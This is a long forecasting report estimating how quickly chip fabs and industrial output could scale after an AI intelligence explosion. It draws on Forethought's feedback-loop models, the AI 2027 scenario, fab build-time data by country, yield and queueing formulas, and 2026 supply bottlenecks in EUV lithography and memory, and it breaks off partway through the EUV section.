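# How Long Chip Manufacturing and Industry Would Take to Scale After an Intelligence Explosion

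## The order of events and the quantity to be estimated

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that years of normal progress happen in months or less. An industrial expansion is a period of very fast growth in physical production, as AI systems direct the building of factories, machines and robots. Some authors call its self-reinforcing form, in which robot factories build more robot factories, the industrial explosion. Many forecasters expect the intelligence explosion to come first, so that for some time AI that outperforms every human expert will have only the mines, power stations and chip factories that people built before it. The length of that interval affects how soon a country with a lead in AI could turn that lead into military or economic dominance, and how soon the world's supply of computing power could multiply.

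The older of the two ideas, the intelligence explosion, comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion by its speed. It occurs when AI drives AI progress so strongly that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. This definition doesn't require new factories. The acceleration could come from better software on existing chips, from better chips, or from more chips, and how long industry takes to follow depends a good deal on which of these is the source.

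### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates these routes. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and ways to get more out of a trained model, and the improved model carries out the next round of research. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI processors, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their patterns. Existing factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running more fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) and by mining and transporting the raw materials. The extra chips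 train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more fabs.

| Loop | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new frontier model, less for refinements to an existing one | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Months to bring a new technology into fabs, many months to print a stock of chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
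| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | About 80% | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

The last two columns are the authors' rough guesses, which leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. A loop "accelerates" if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. "Room to grow" refers to effective computing power, which is raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The loop with the longest delay is also the most likely to keep accelerating, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, while twice as many researchers rarely make twice as many discoveries. Industry could therefore start slowly and still grow very fast later.

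The delays matter because improvements compound. If a round of software improvement takes three months and building a fab takes three years (an illustrative figure), the software loop runs twelve times before the production loop runs once. This is why Forethought expects software to drive most of the early progress, even if AI takes over chip research and software research on the same day.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and shows how it limits growth. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round, that round ends at time tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ. He uses a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and by the end of year four there have been infinitely many doublings. If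 no round can take less than six months, every doubling from the third onwards takes six months. Growth is still very fast, but it is exponential and never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord proves that no gain per round, however large, can produce such a runaway unless the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough, and he thinks it highly unlikely that they can shrink without limit. In chip production, the physical minimum is the time it takes to build a fab and get working chips out of it.

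### Why industry should come later

Davidson and Hadshar, two of the same authors, took up the physical side in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025). They call it a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They give three reasons for expecting industry to lag.

They expect AI to take over cognitive tasks before physical ones. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than the whole economy, and those tasks leave plenty of records to learn from and happen entirely on computers, whereas data about physical work is expensive to gather. Forethought adds that AI companies can observe their own workflows directly and generate the training data themselves. Chip research is harder to learn, since much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that are not AI companies, and testing an idea often requires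 a physical experiment. Chip production is harder still, because it combines mental and manual tasks from every part of a long supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

Their next reason, the weakest of the three, is that robots improve more slowly than AI chips and algorithms. AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while the authors guess that robots take one to four years. The figure for robots is based on Goldman Sachs's estimates of how fast robot costs fall. The bank's recent figure of 40% a year means their efficiency doubles every 1.4 years, which is faster than chips. Robots clearly improve more slowly than chips only under the bank's earlier forecast of 15–20% a year, though they improve more slowly than algorithms under both figures.

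The last reason is that each round of growth takes longer for physical work than for mental work. Once a company has trained a capable model, it can run many copies at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single frontier developer already owns enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that an expert-level system needs about as much of it as today's systems do. The first perfect humanoid robot, by contrast, would be a single machine, and producing millions would take years. A complex factory also takes longer to build than a model takes to train. This argument seems the strongest because it holds even if AI masters physical and mental work on the same day.

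In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect abundant AI labour to create a similar asymmetry within research. Fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments would speed up least. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people and institutions do not speed up along with AI. New manufacturing processes and buildings need both experiments and permissions.

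### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this sequence, a scenario that describes one possible path among many. In its faster ending, a fictional American company has an AI by March 2027 that can do the work of its best programmers, faster and more cheaply. By August the AI matches the best human researchers at all the cognitive work of AI research, and by December the company has superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The physical world has hardly changed by then. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones with few rules, where the AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year the zones produce a million new robots a month.

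*AI 2027* puts twelve months between superintelligence and the production of a million robots a month, by analogy with the conversion of car plants into aircraft plants during the Second World War. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the American government, was producing one aircraft an hour three years after the original request, and the scenario assumes that superintelligence could make a comparable change in one year. Alexander says he is sceptical of this step and defers to his co-authors on it. The estimate also covers only robots made in converted factories. Converted car plants do not make AI processors, so the date when robot production reaches a million a month cannot be used as the date when new fabs open.

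The authors are also very uncertain about the dates. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. If it were five times slower, the nine months between the superhuman programmer and superintelligence would become nearly four years.

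As of late 2026, the intelligence explosion has not begun, according to Chan and colleagues, who judge that the gains from automating AI research are still below the necessary threshold but probably approaching it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of its research work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reports that researchers at the frontier companies have largely stopped writing code themselves. Yet the best systems still fail at some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

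### Objections to the order

Robots may become widespread before AI can automate research. Many machines, such as drones and cars, already have adequate bodies and mainly lack a good controller, and an AI that falls well short of automating research might be able to control them. Superhuman AI would then start with a robot workforce. The evidence for this is limited so far. Davidson and Hadshar reported in 2025 that the world's stock of robots had most recently taken six years to double, and that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Early robots would shorten the wait for new factories but not remove it, because they would still have to build the fab and fill it with machines. Davidson and Hadshar also make the order of events less strict by expecting the first physical gains to come from AI that directs human workers, which requires no robots and could begin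 as soon as the AI is capable enough.

The more serious objection is that software progress may stall until more chips exist. AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many can be run. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments require proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Diminishing returns could also slow progress. Researchers measure them with r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the AI workforce then grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, and fades if r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose figures the paper uses, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, but in two of the three the 90% interval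 includes values below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander replies that cleverer researchers use computing power better. He and his co-authors asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and the same chips. Most answered "somewhat faster", and these small gains would then compound. Their answers are weak evidence because they were guessing about a situation none of them had been in.

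If software progress stalls, the order of events changes. Forethought describes a "gradual" case, in which neither software nor chip technology is enough, and acceleration builds up only as AI-run fabs add to the chip supply, starting at about the pace of 2020–2024. In its "bumpy" case, a rapid software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain and is followed by slower growth from better and more numerous chips. In the gradual case, new fabs help cause the intelligence explosion, so it makes little sense to ask how long after it they arrive. The question still makes sense in the bumpy case, though the AI directing the construction may be much less capable than the one in *AI 2027*. The authors give the software loop a 50% chance of producing sustained acceleration, but a burst that later fades could still produce superhuman AI. An estimate of the delay is therefore conditional on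 software getting far enough by itself, which is far from certain but likely enough to plan for.

### What "how many months" leaves open

The gap is the time between the intelligence explosion and a stated industrial result. Two well-informed people can give very different estimates of its length without disagreeing about the world, because they have different starting points, results or conditions in mind.

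Take the start. On the dates of *AI 2027*, the gap before a million robots a month is 21 months from the superhuman programmer, 16 from the superhuman researcher and 12 from superintelligence. The explosion itself may have no obvious first day. Chan and colleagues model one in which AI has fully automated AI research and software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking about 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings then take

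4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

after which progress runs more than ten times as fast as at the beginning. Someone who counts from the first doubling and someone who counts from the tenfold pace will disagree by 17 months about the opening of the same fab. The day on which superhuman AI first exists is a cleaner start, with superhuman AI defined as AI that does every cognitive task better than the best people, though it may have no robots of its own.

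The end needs the same care, and four end points come up again and again in discussions of the subject.

The first chips from a new fab arrive on a specific date. A fab counts as new only if nobody had begun work on it before the start, because a half-finished fab could deliver chips within months and would provide little evidence of what superhuman AI can speed up.

Leading-edge output is the rate at which fabs produce chips using the newest manufacturing processes, as they do for the main AI processors. Existing fabs could raise this rate by getting more working chips out of each wafer, so output might double before any new fab opens. It might also not double until long afterwards, if memory chips or some other input runs short. Output was already growing before the explosion, so "doubled" needs to be defined as either twice the level on the starting day or twice what output would have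 been without the explosion.

Replacing the installed base means replacing all the AI chips in use at a given moment, measured by their total computing power. This would be necessary under treaties that require countries to swap their chips for ones whose use other parties can check or limit. The size of the existing stock matters as much as the speed of production, so a faster build-up before the treaty makes replacement take longer.

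An industry doubles by itself when robots and factories make more robots and factories without depending on human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of roughly a year, as does Binder. That estimate excludes the time between the arrival of superhuman AI and the start of this process.

The question must also specify the conditions under which the building takes place. These include whether the builder has as much money as it can use, and whether governments waive permits, as in the special zones of *AI 2027*, or each project must wait for approval. They also include whether capable robots are available or the AI must direct human crews, whether the firms that supply the machines are willing to sell, and whether those firms' countries are at peace. A forecast of 15 months with every permit waived and a forecast of 40 months under ordinary law may make the same assumptions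 about the engineering.

### The basic formula

Once the start, the end point and the conditions are settled, the estimate becomes a matter of scheduling. Builders of large plants list the steps of a project and note which ones must wait for others. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is the critical path, and it sets the earliest finishing date. Steps off that path run in parallel and add nothing. Each step on the path then splits into two parts: a fixed waiting time w, which no amount of thinking shortens, and compressible work c, which goes faster when better minds plan and direct it. The speed-up factor s is how many times faster the compressible part goes with superhuman AI than without it. Adding up the steps gives

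T = Σ (wᵢ + cᵢ / sᵢ).

Suppose that a project takes 36 months today, 12 of waiting and 24 of work that AI can speed up. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real fab. If AI doubles the speed of the work, the project takes 12 + 12 = 24 months. A tenfold speed-up gives 12 + 2.4 = 14.4 months, which makes the whole project only two and a half times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up gives 12.24 months, and no speed-up gives less than 12. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that does not get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get.

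Once the speed-up factor is large, the split between waiting and work therefore matters more than the factor itself. In the example, raising the factor from 10 to 20 saves 1.2 months. If six of the twelve waiting months turned out to be compressible, the total at a factor of 10 would be 6 + 3 = 9 months, a saving of 5.4. A wait described as "fixed" may be unavoidable only with known methods, and Forethought expects AI systems to look for faster ways of building fabs. The total should then include the time needed to invent and test a new method.

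A speed-up can also change which chain of steps is the critical path. Suppose the same project also needs machines from a supplier, which take 18 months of waiting and 6 months of compressible work to arrive. Today those 24 months don't delay the project, because the main chain takes 36. If compressible work on both chains becomes ten times faster, the main chain falls to 14.4 months but the supplier's falls only to 18.6, so the project's length now depends on when the machines arrive. An estimate based only on today's critical path will therefore be too short.

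The speed-up factor measures how much faster a given step gets done, not how fast the AI thinks. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which, in September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human each think about 50 times as fast as a person. Software progress is still only about 50 times faster than it would be with humans alone, because experiments have to wait for chips. If such a large workforce speeds up an entirely digital field by only that much, the speed-up on a building site should be far smaller.

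The formula can be used to check the claim behind that scenario's robots, that superintelligence could do in one year what took three at Willow Run. In the example with 12 months of waiting, cutting the total from 36 months to 12 would require an infinite speed-up of everything else. With a tenfold speed-up of everything else, waiting could account for at most about 9.3 of the original 36 months.

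## How long a leading-edge fab takes to build today

A leading-edge fab today takes roughly two and a half to five years to go from the first permit applications to the first production wafers, and perhaps another year to reach full output. The range is wide partly because build times differ between countries and partly because people count different stages. To judge which months superhuman AI would save, we need to know what builders now spend them on.

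### How a fab makes a chip

A fab makes dozens or hundreds of chips on each wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. It builds them one layer at a time by repeating a few operations. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of conducting or insulating material. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and developing the coating leaves parts of the film bare. An etching machine removes the bare parts, and a cleaning machine washes off the residue. The transistors come first, and the wiring that connects them goes on top. A leading-edge wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps, which have to happen in order because each layer sits on the one below.

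A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so all this happens in a cleanroom. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab with four levels, three of which support the cleanroom. That fab holds 1,200 production machines, which the industry calls tools, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. According to Semiconductor Digest, the largest new fabs hold about 2,000 tools with an average of 50 pipe and cable connections each, or about 100,000 in total. Such a fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building is only $4–6 billion.

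### From an empty site to the first tools

A chipmaker first needs land, water, electricity and permission to build. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, required more than 600 permits, according to the *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) by NIST, the agency that administers American chip subsidies. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives typical durations from Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs. Permits and design take 14 to 20 months in the United States and 6 to 13 in Taiwan. Construction starts at the low end of each range, in month 14 in the United States and month 6 in Taiwan, so builders apparently break ground while some design work continues.

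TSMC then builds in three phases, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). Contractors put up the core and shell (the foundations, steel frame and outer walls), then install the cleanroom and the mechanical, electrical and piping systems, and finally connect the tools. iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning* allows 12–18 months for the basic building, 6–12 for the process systems and 6–12 for installing and qualifying tools, though these figures are only a rough indication because they come from a software vendor's guide. If the phases ran one after another, they would take 24 to 42 months.

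The phases overlap because builders can finish a large fab in pieces. At Intel's site in Chandler, Arizona, workers began blowing filtered air through the cleanroom when only its first section was weather-tight, as I-Connect007's *Intel's Arizona Expansion Marks Construction Milestone* reports. At TSMC's first Arizona fab, the first tools arrived in December 2022, 20 months after construction began, and crews were still working on the specialty gas and hazardous waste buildings in May 2024.

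Overlap has limits because pipes and cables must end exactly where each tool will stand, and a late change to the list of tools can force crews to redo finished work. *Closing the Loop*, an account by the construction company JE Dunn, therefore recommends planning backwards from tool installation. Delivery is also a large operation. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that one extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns and is sold only by ASML, travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

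### From the first tools to full volume

Once enough tools work, engineers qualify the process. They run test wafers, measure the results, adjust the machines and repeat until the chips meet their specification. Customers also test the chips before they place large orders. The pace depends partly on cycle time, which is how long a wafer takes to go through every step in the fab. Common industry figures are about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for a leading-edge one. If every adjustment needed a complete 16-week run, engineers would manage about three rounds a year. They speed this up by testing short groups of steps separately, but the chips still have to meet their specification after a complete run.

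Most of the cycle time is waiting. A ratio of about three between total time and processing time is ordinary, so a wafer that spends 16 weeks in the fab may spend only five of them in machines. For the other eleven it stands in a queue or moves between tools. Queues form because tools are expensive and owners keep them busy, because wafers return to the same lithography machines dozens of times, and because machines break down. Queueing theory gives an approximation for a single machine:

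waiting time ≈ V × u / (1 − u) × processing time,

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy and V measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. Take V = 0.25 as an illustration. At 90% utilisation a wafer waits 2.25 times as long as its processing takes, which makes the total 3.25 times the processing time. At 80% the total falls to twice the processing time. The owner gives up a ninth of the output and shortens the cycle by almost 40%.

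A fab can therefore rush a few priority wafers through by letting them jump the queues, but it can't rush every wafer. The first wafers in a new fab move through an almost empty building, so their completion date is a poor guide to normal production. A new fab also takes time to reach normal output. If it starts 20,000 wafers a month and each takes four months to finish, it must build up 80,000 unfinished wafers before it delivers 20,000 a month.

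Not all the chips on those wafers will work. The share that do is the yield, and it usually starts low and rises as engineers find the causes of defects. In the simplest model, defects land at random and any defect kills a chip, so

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a new fab has 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres then has a yield of 61%, while an AI processor of 800 square millimetres has a yield of 2%. If engineers cut the defects to 0.1, the yields become 90% and 45%. The defect rates here are illustrative, and designers soften the effect by including spare sections that can replace faulty ones. Still, a fab can be selling phone chips profitably well before it can make large AI processors at a reasonable cost.

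The chip sizes in that example match a real comparison. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yield there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that most early Arizona production consisted of chips of about 100 square millimetres, while the Tainan fab was making Nvidia processors of close to 800 square millimetres. TSMC had also been running the same process in Taiwan for more than two years. The result shows that an experienced company can transfer a mature process quickly, but it provides little evidence about a fab that opens with a new process, where engineers have to find the causes of defects for the first time.

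Even a fab with good yield can lose wafers when a supplier fails. An outage at a gas plant run by Linde sent impure gases into TSMC's Arizona fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The site's profit fell from $140 million in one quarter to $1.4 million in the next, though TSMC has not disclosed how much of the drop the outage caused.

Fabs reach full volume later still, because owners install tools in batches. NIST estimated that the tools working in the first Arizona fab by April 2024, 16 months after the first ones arrived, would support 50–70% of the planned wafer capacity. Ramping up a new process across several fabs can take years. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025 and expects annual capacity to more than double between 2026 and 2027, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026), a report on the company's October earnings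 call. That growth comes from several fabs in two cities, so it does not show how quickly a single fab reaches full volume.

### Build times by country

VerWey, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compiled the largest sample, about 635 greenfield fabs (new projects rather than expansions of existing ones) from the industry database World Fab Forecast. All of them began construction and entered production between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to production. The table shows his regional averages in months beside the Exyte figures from 2025.

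| Region | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 | Construction start to production, 2010–2020 | Exyte: before construction | Exyte: construction | Exyte: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 22 | 21 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| China | 23 | 22 | – | – | – |
| Europe | 23 (with the Middle East) | – | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 24 (all the Americas) | 30 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
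| Southeast Asia | 26 | – | 7 | 16 (Singapore and Malaysia) | 23 |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, although the later figure covers only 22 fabs. China finished 95 fabs in the 2010s, taking 675 days on average. The sample mixes leading-edge plants with much simpler ones, but larger fabs took no longer than the rest. In the five places with fabs built for at least 100,000 wafers a month, average build times for those fabs ranged from 655 to 731 days.

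Exyte allows 13 months for construction in Taiwan, while VerWey's average for the 2010s is 21, probably because the two sets of figures stop at different points. Semiconductor Digest reports that Exyte's American total of 38 months runs until wafer production can start, but Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* ends the Taiwanese total of 19 months at "handover", when the builder passes the facility to its owner. Handover fits the numbers better because it leaves about eight months in Taiwan, and about six in the United States, for installing the remaining tools and qualifying the process. The samples differ in age and type, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

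### Projects with dated milestones

Averages conceal delays that have nothing to do with engineering. The following projects show how large these can be.

| Project | Construction began | Production | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | April 2022 | Mass production at the end of 2024 | About 32 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | Volume production in late 2024 | About 43 |
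| Micron New York, first fab | January 2026 | Opening planned for July–September 2030 | 54–56 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | February 2022 | Volume production planned for July–September 2027 | 65–67 |

TSMC opened its fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, in February 2024, 22 months after work began, and people often cite it as proof of how fast a fab can be built. Focus Taiwan reports that mass production started only at the end of that year. The fab makes older types of chip with processes that TSMC had run for years, so it is better evidence of how quickly builders can finish a fab in Japan than of how long a leading-edge fab takes.

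TSMC's newest fabs in Tainan, Taiwan, are better evidence on that point, although so far they are only plans. In October 2026 the company announced another 3-nanometre fab there, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. A second Tainan fab has an even shorter official timetable. TrendForce (2026) reported in April that TSMC would add it and begin volume production in the first half of 2027, nine to 14 months later. Construction alone takes 13 months on average in Taiwan, so TSMC had probably begun work or had a usable building before it announced the second fab.

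TSMC's first Arizona fab lost time during tool installation. In July 2023 the company postponed mass production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's review *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Local unions opposed TSMC's plan to bring in workers from Taiwan, and the two sides did not reach an agreement until that December. TSMC recovered some of the delay and started volume production in the last quarter of 2024.

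The second Arizona fab will take the longest of the four, at 65 months, but much of that time was TSMC's choice. TSMC first planned production for 2026, postponed it partly because it was unsure of its federal subsidy, and later brought it forward from 2028 to 2027 when demand for AI chips grew. Builders had finished the structure by April 2026, and in October crews were installing tools. A fab whose owner is in a hurry would take much less than 65 months.

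Intel and Micron have also missed their original dates. Intel moved the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand. Its Fab 52 in Arizona, begun in 2021, was due to come online in 2024, according to ENR's *Intel's $20B Arizona Chip Plant Project Poised to Make National Impact*. It was operational by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026). Micron moved its New York fab from 2028 to 2030 before construction had started. County officials blamed shortages of labour and supplies, and Micron said it had based the new schedule on fabs built elsewhere, such as TSMC's in Arizona.

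The most ambitious current plan is Terafab, a chip complex for Elon Musk's companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. *Inside Terafab* (Yu 2026) puts the investment at $16.8 billion. That would pay for a first stage in Grimes County, Texas, and the total could reach $119 billion, according to *Dünyanın en değerli binası ilmek ilmek inşa ediliyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The finished complex would have over 9 million square metres of space. Tesla began building a research fab at its existing Texas factory in April 2026. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex 2026), a local news article, gives a 2027 target for test chips and a 2028 timeline for the project.

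In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, confirmed talks with Terafab but said the arrangements were undecided and that TSMC would have to run any fab involved. Test chips from a research line seem possible by the end of 2027, 20 months after work began, because a small line needs few tools and doesn't need a high yield. Volume production in Grimes County by the end of 2028 would come 28 months after the August 2026 announcement, whereas construction and installation took 43 months at TSMC's first Arizona fab. Terafab has not produced any chips yet, so it isn't evidence that anyone can build a leading-edge fab in the United States that quickly.

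### Why the same company builds faster in one place than another

TSMC copied its Arizona fabs as closely as it could from Fab 18 in Tainan, so differences in design explain little of the delay in Arizona. According to Exyte, a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, with eight of the extra months before construction and eleven during it.

The first eight come mainly from permits. Taiwan limits how long certain approvals can take, and Patel and colleagues estimate that American permitting takes about twice as long. VerWey notes that federal environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but most fabs do not wait that long. TSMC began building in Arizona three years before NIST published its draft assessment, which concerned subsidies for equipment, and in 2024 Congress exempted certain subsidised fabs from this kind of review. Micron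 still needed an impact statement because its site includes more than 200 acres of wetland.

Working hours help explain the other eleven. Builders in Taiwan work around the clock, while those in the United States and Europe do not. A large fab takes 30–40 million hours of labour. At an assumed 170 hours per worker per month, 35 million hours require about 8,600 full-time workers over 24 months, or 16,000 over 13 months. A second or third shift lets a company employ more workers without crowding the site, if it can find them.

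Experience also reduces the number of hours. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz told Semiconductor Digest that Taiwanese construction drawings contain about half the detail of Western ones because the crews build fabs constantly and already know what to do. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* found few American builders with comparable experience after two decades without large-scale fab construction. TSMC also hires specialist contractors directly instead of giving the whole project to one firm, and in Taiwan it can get almost anything it needs from suppliers within an hour. It brought some of its usual contractors to Arizona, but much of the supply chain stayed in Asia.

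### Adding up the stages

These figures give a fast and a slow present-day case, in months. Both assume that the owner wants the fab as soon as possible and can get its tools without a long wait, though shortages of EUV machines may cause one.

| Stage | Fast case: Taiwan | Slow case: United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction | 6 | 14 | Builder's published averages |
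| Shell, cleanroom and utilities until handover | 13 | 24 | Builder's published averages |
| Remaining tool installation and process qualification | 8 | 15 | Subtraction from observed totals |
| First production wafers pass through the fab | 4 | 4 | Common industry range |
| **First production wafers finished** | **31** | **57** | Sum |
| Rise of yield and output to full volume | 9 | 18 | Assumption |
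| **Full volume** | **40** | **75** | Sum |

The eight months in the fast case are the 21-month Taiwanese average minus 13 months of construction, assuming the database records the start of production. The 15 months in the slow case are the first Arizona fab's 43 months minus construction and one cycle time. The rise to full volume is the least certain entry because no published sample measures it.

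Measuring the fast case to the first production wafers instead of full volume would understate it by nine months, and measuring to the handover would understate it by 21. Counting from the announcement adds another error, which can make the build time look too long or too short. Intel announced its Ohio dates years before it could meet them, whereas TSMC announced its second Arizona fab ten months after construction had begun.

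A builder who already has a site and permits gets the first production wafers 25 months after breaking ground in the fast case and 43 months after in the slow case. In Taiwan, experienced crews, nearby suppliers and round-the-clock work already save that 18-month difference without superhuman AI.

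## What limits chip output besides the number of fabs

A fab in Taiwan can be finished in 31 months only if its owner gets the machines in time, and in 2026 chipmakers often can't get them. One company makes the lithography machines, and another makes the mirrors inside them. An AI processor also needs memory chips, packaging and electricity to work. A shortage of any of these can limit the supply of AI chips, however many fabs are ready.

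### How to find the scarcest input

These inputs can't replace one another, since extra processors are useless without memory to feed them. Output is therefore the smallest of the amounts that each input would allow by itself:

output = minimum of xᵢ / aᵢ,

where xᵢ is the supply of input i and aᵢ is the amount that one unit of output requires. The AI industry often counts chips by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt of chips is as many as a one-gigawatt data centre can run, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

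Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, said in an early 2026 interview that the main inputs for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors are about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. If fabs could supply 1.1 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, enough for 20 gigawatts, but only 2.55 million memory wafers, enough for 15, output would be 15 gigawatts a year. Another processor fab would not increase it. A third more memory would raise output to 20 gigawatts, where processors would become the limit.

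The scarcest input changes as companies relieve each shortage. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, names advanced packaging as a constraint in 2023, power as the most common one in 2024 and 2025, and chip manufacturing as the tightest in 2026. The current shortage is therefore a poor guide to the one that would follow an intelligence explosion. Over a year or more, the inputs whose supply grows slowly matter most, because companies have time to fix the other shortages. The table shows the supply chain in 2026, using company announcements for lithography and mostly estimates from CNAS and Patel for the rest.

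| Input | Suppliers | Supply in 2026 | Planned growth | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML only | About 65 standard machines | About 85 in 2027, 110 in 2028 | About 22 weeks to assemble one, plus months for its mirrors |
| EUV optics | Zeiss only | Enough for ASML's output | 25,000 m² of new space at its main site | Months per mirror, years for buildings |
| Immersion lithography machines, for coarser layers | Mostly ASML | About 130 | 30% in 2027, perhaps 30% more in 2028 | Not published |
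| Leading-edge processor wafers | TSMC, about 90% | 3-nanometre lines at or above full capacity | New fabs in Taiwan and Arizona | 2–4 years |
| Memory wafers | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Well below demand | Substantial new space from late 2027 | About 2 years |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Tight but easing | Large expansion since 2023 | Less than for a fab |
| Data centres with power | Many | Short in some places | Varies by region | Under a year for the building |

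### EUV machines and the mirrors inside them

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). These figures exclude the few high-NA machines it sells, a newer type that prints finer patterns. In July ASML (2026) planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. By then buyers had reserved nearly all the machines due in 2027, LaPedus reported in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that both increases together would still fall short of demand, according to the company's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

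ASML can achieve part of this growth by assembling machines faster in its existing factory. It plans to cut the assembly time of a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. ASML could then build roughly 40% more machines a year in the same floor space, which would cover the increase planned for 2027. ASML (2026) told investors in July that its plans needed no new cleanroom space.

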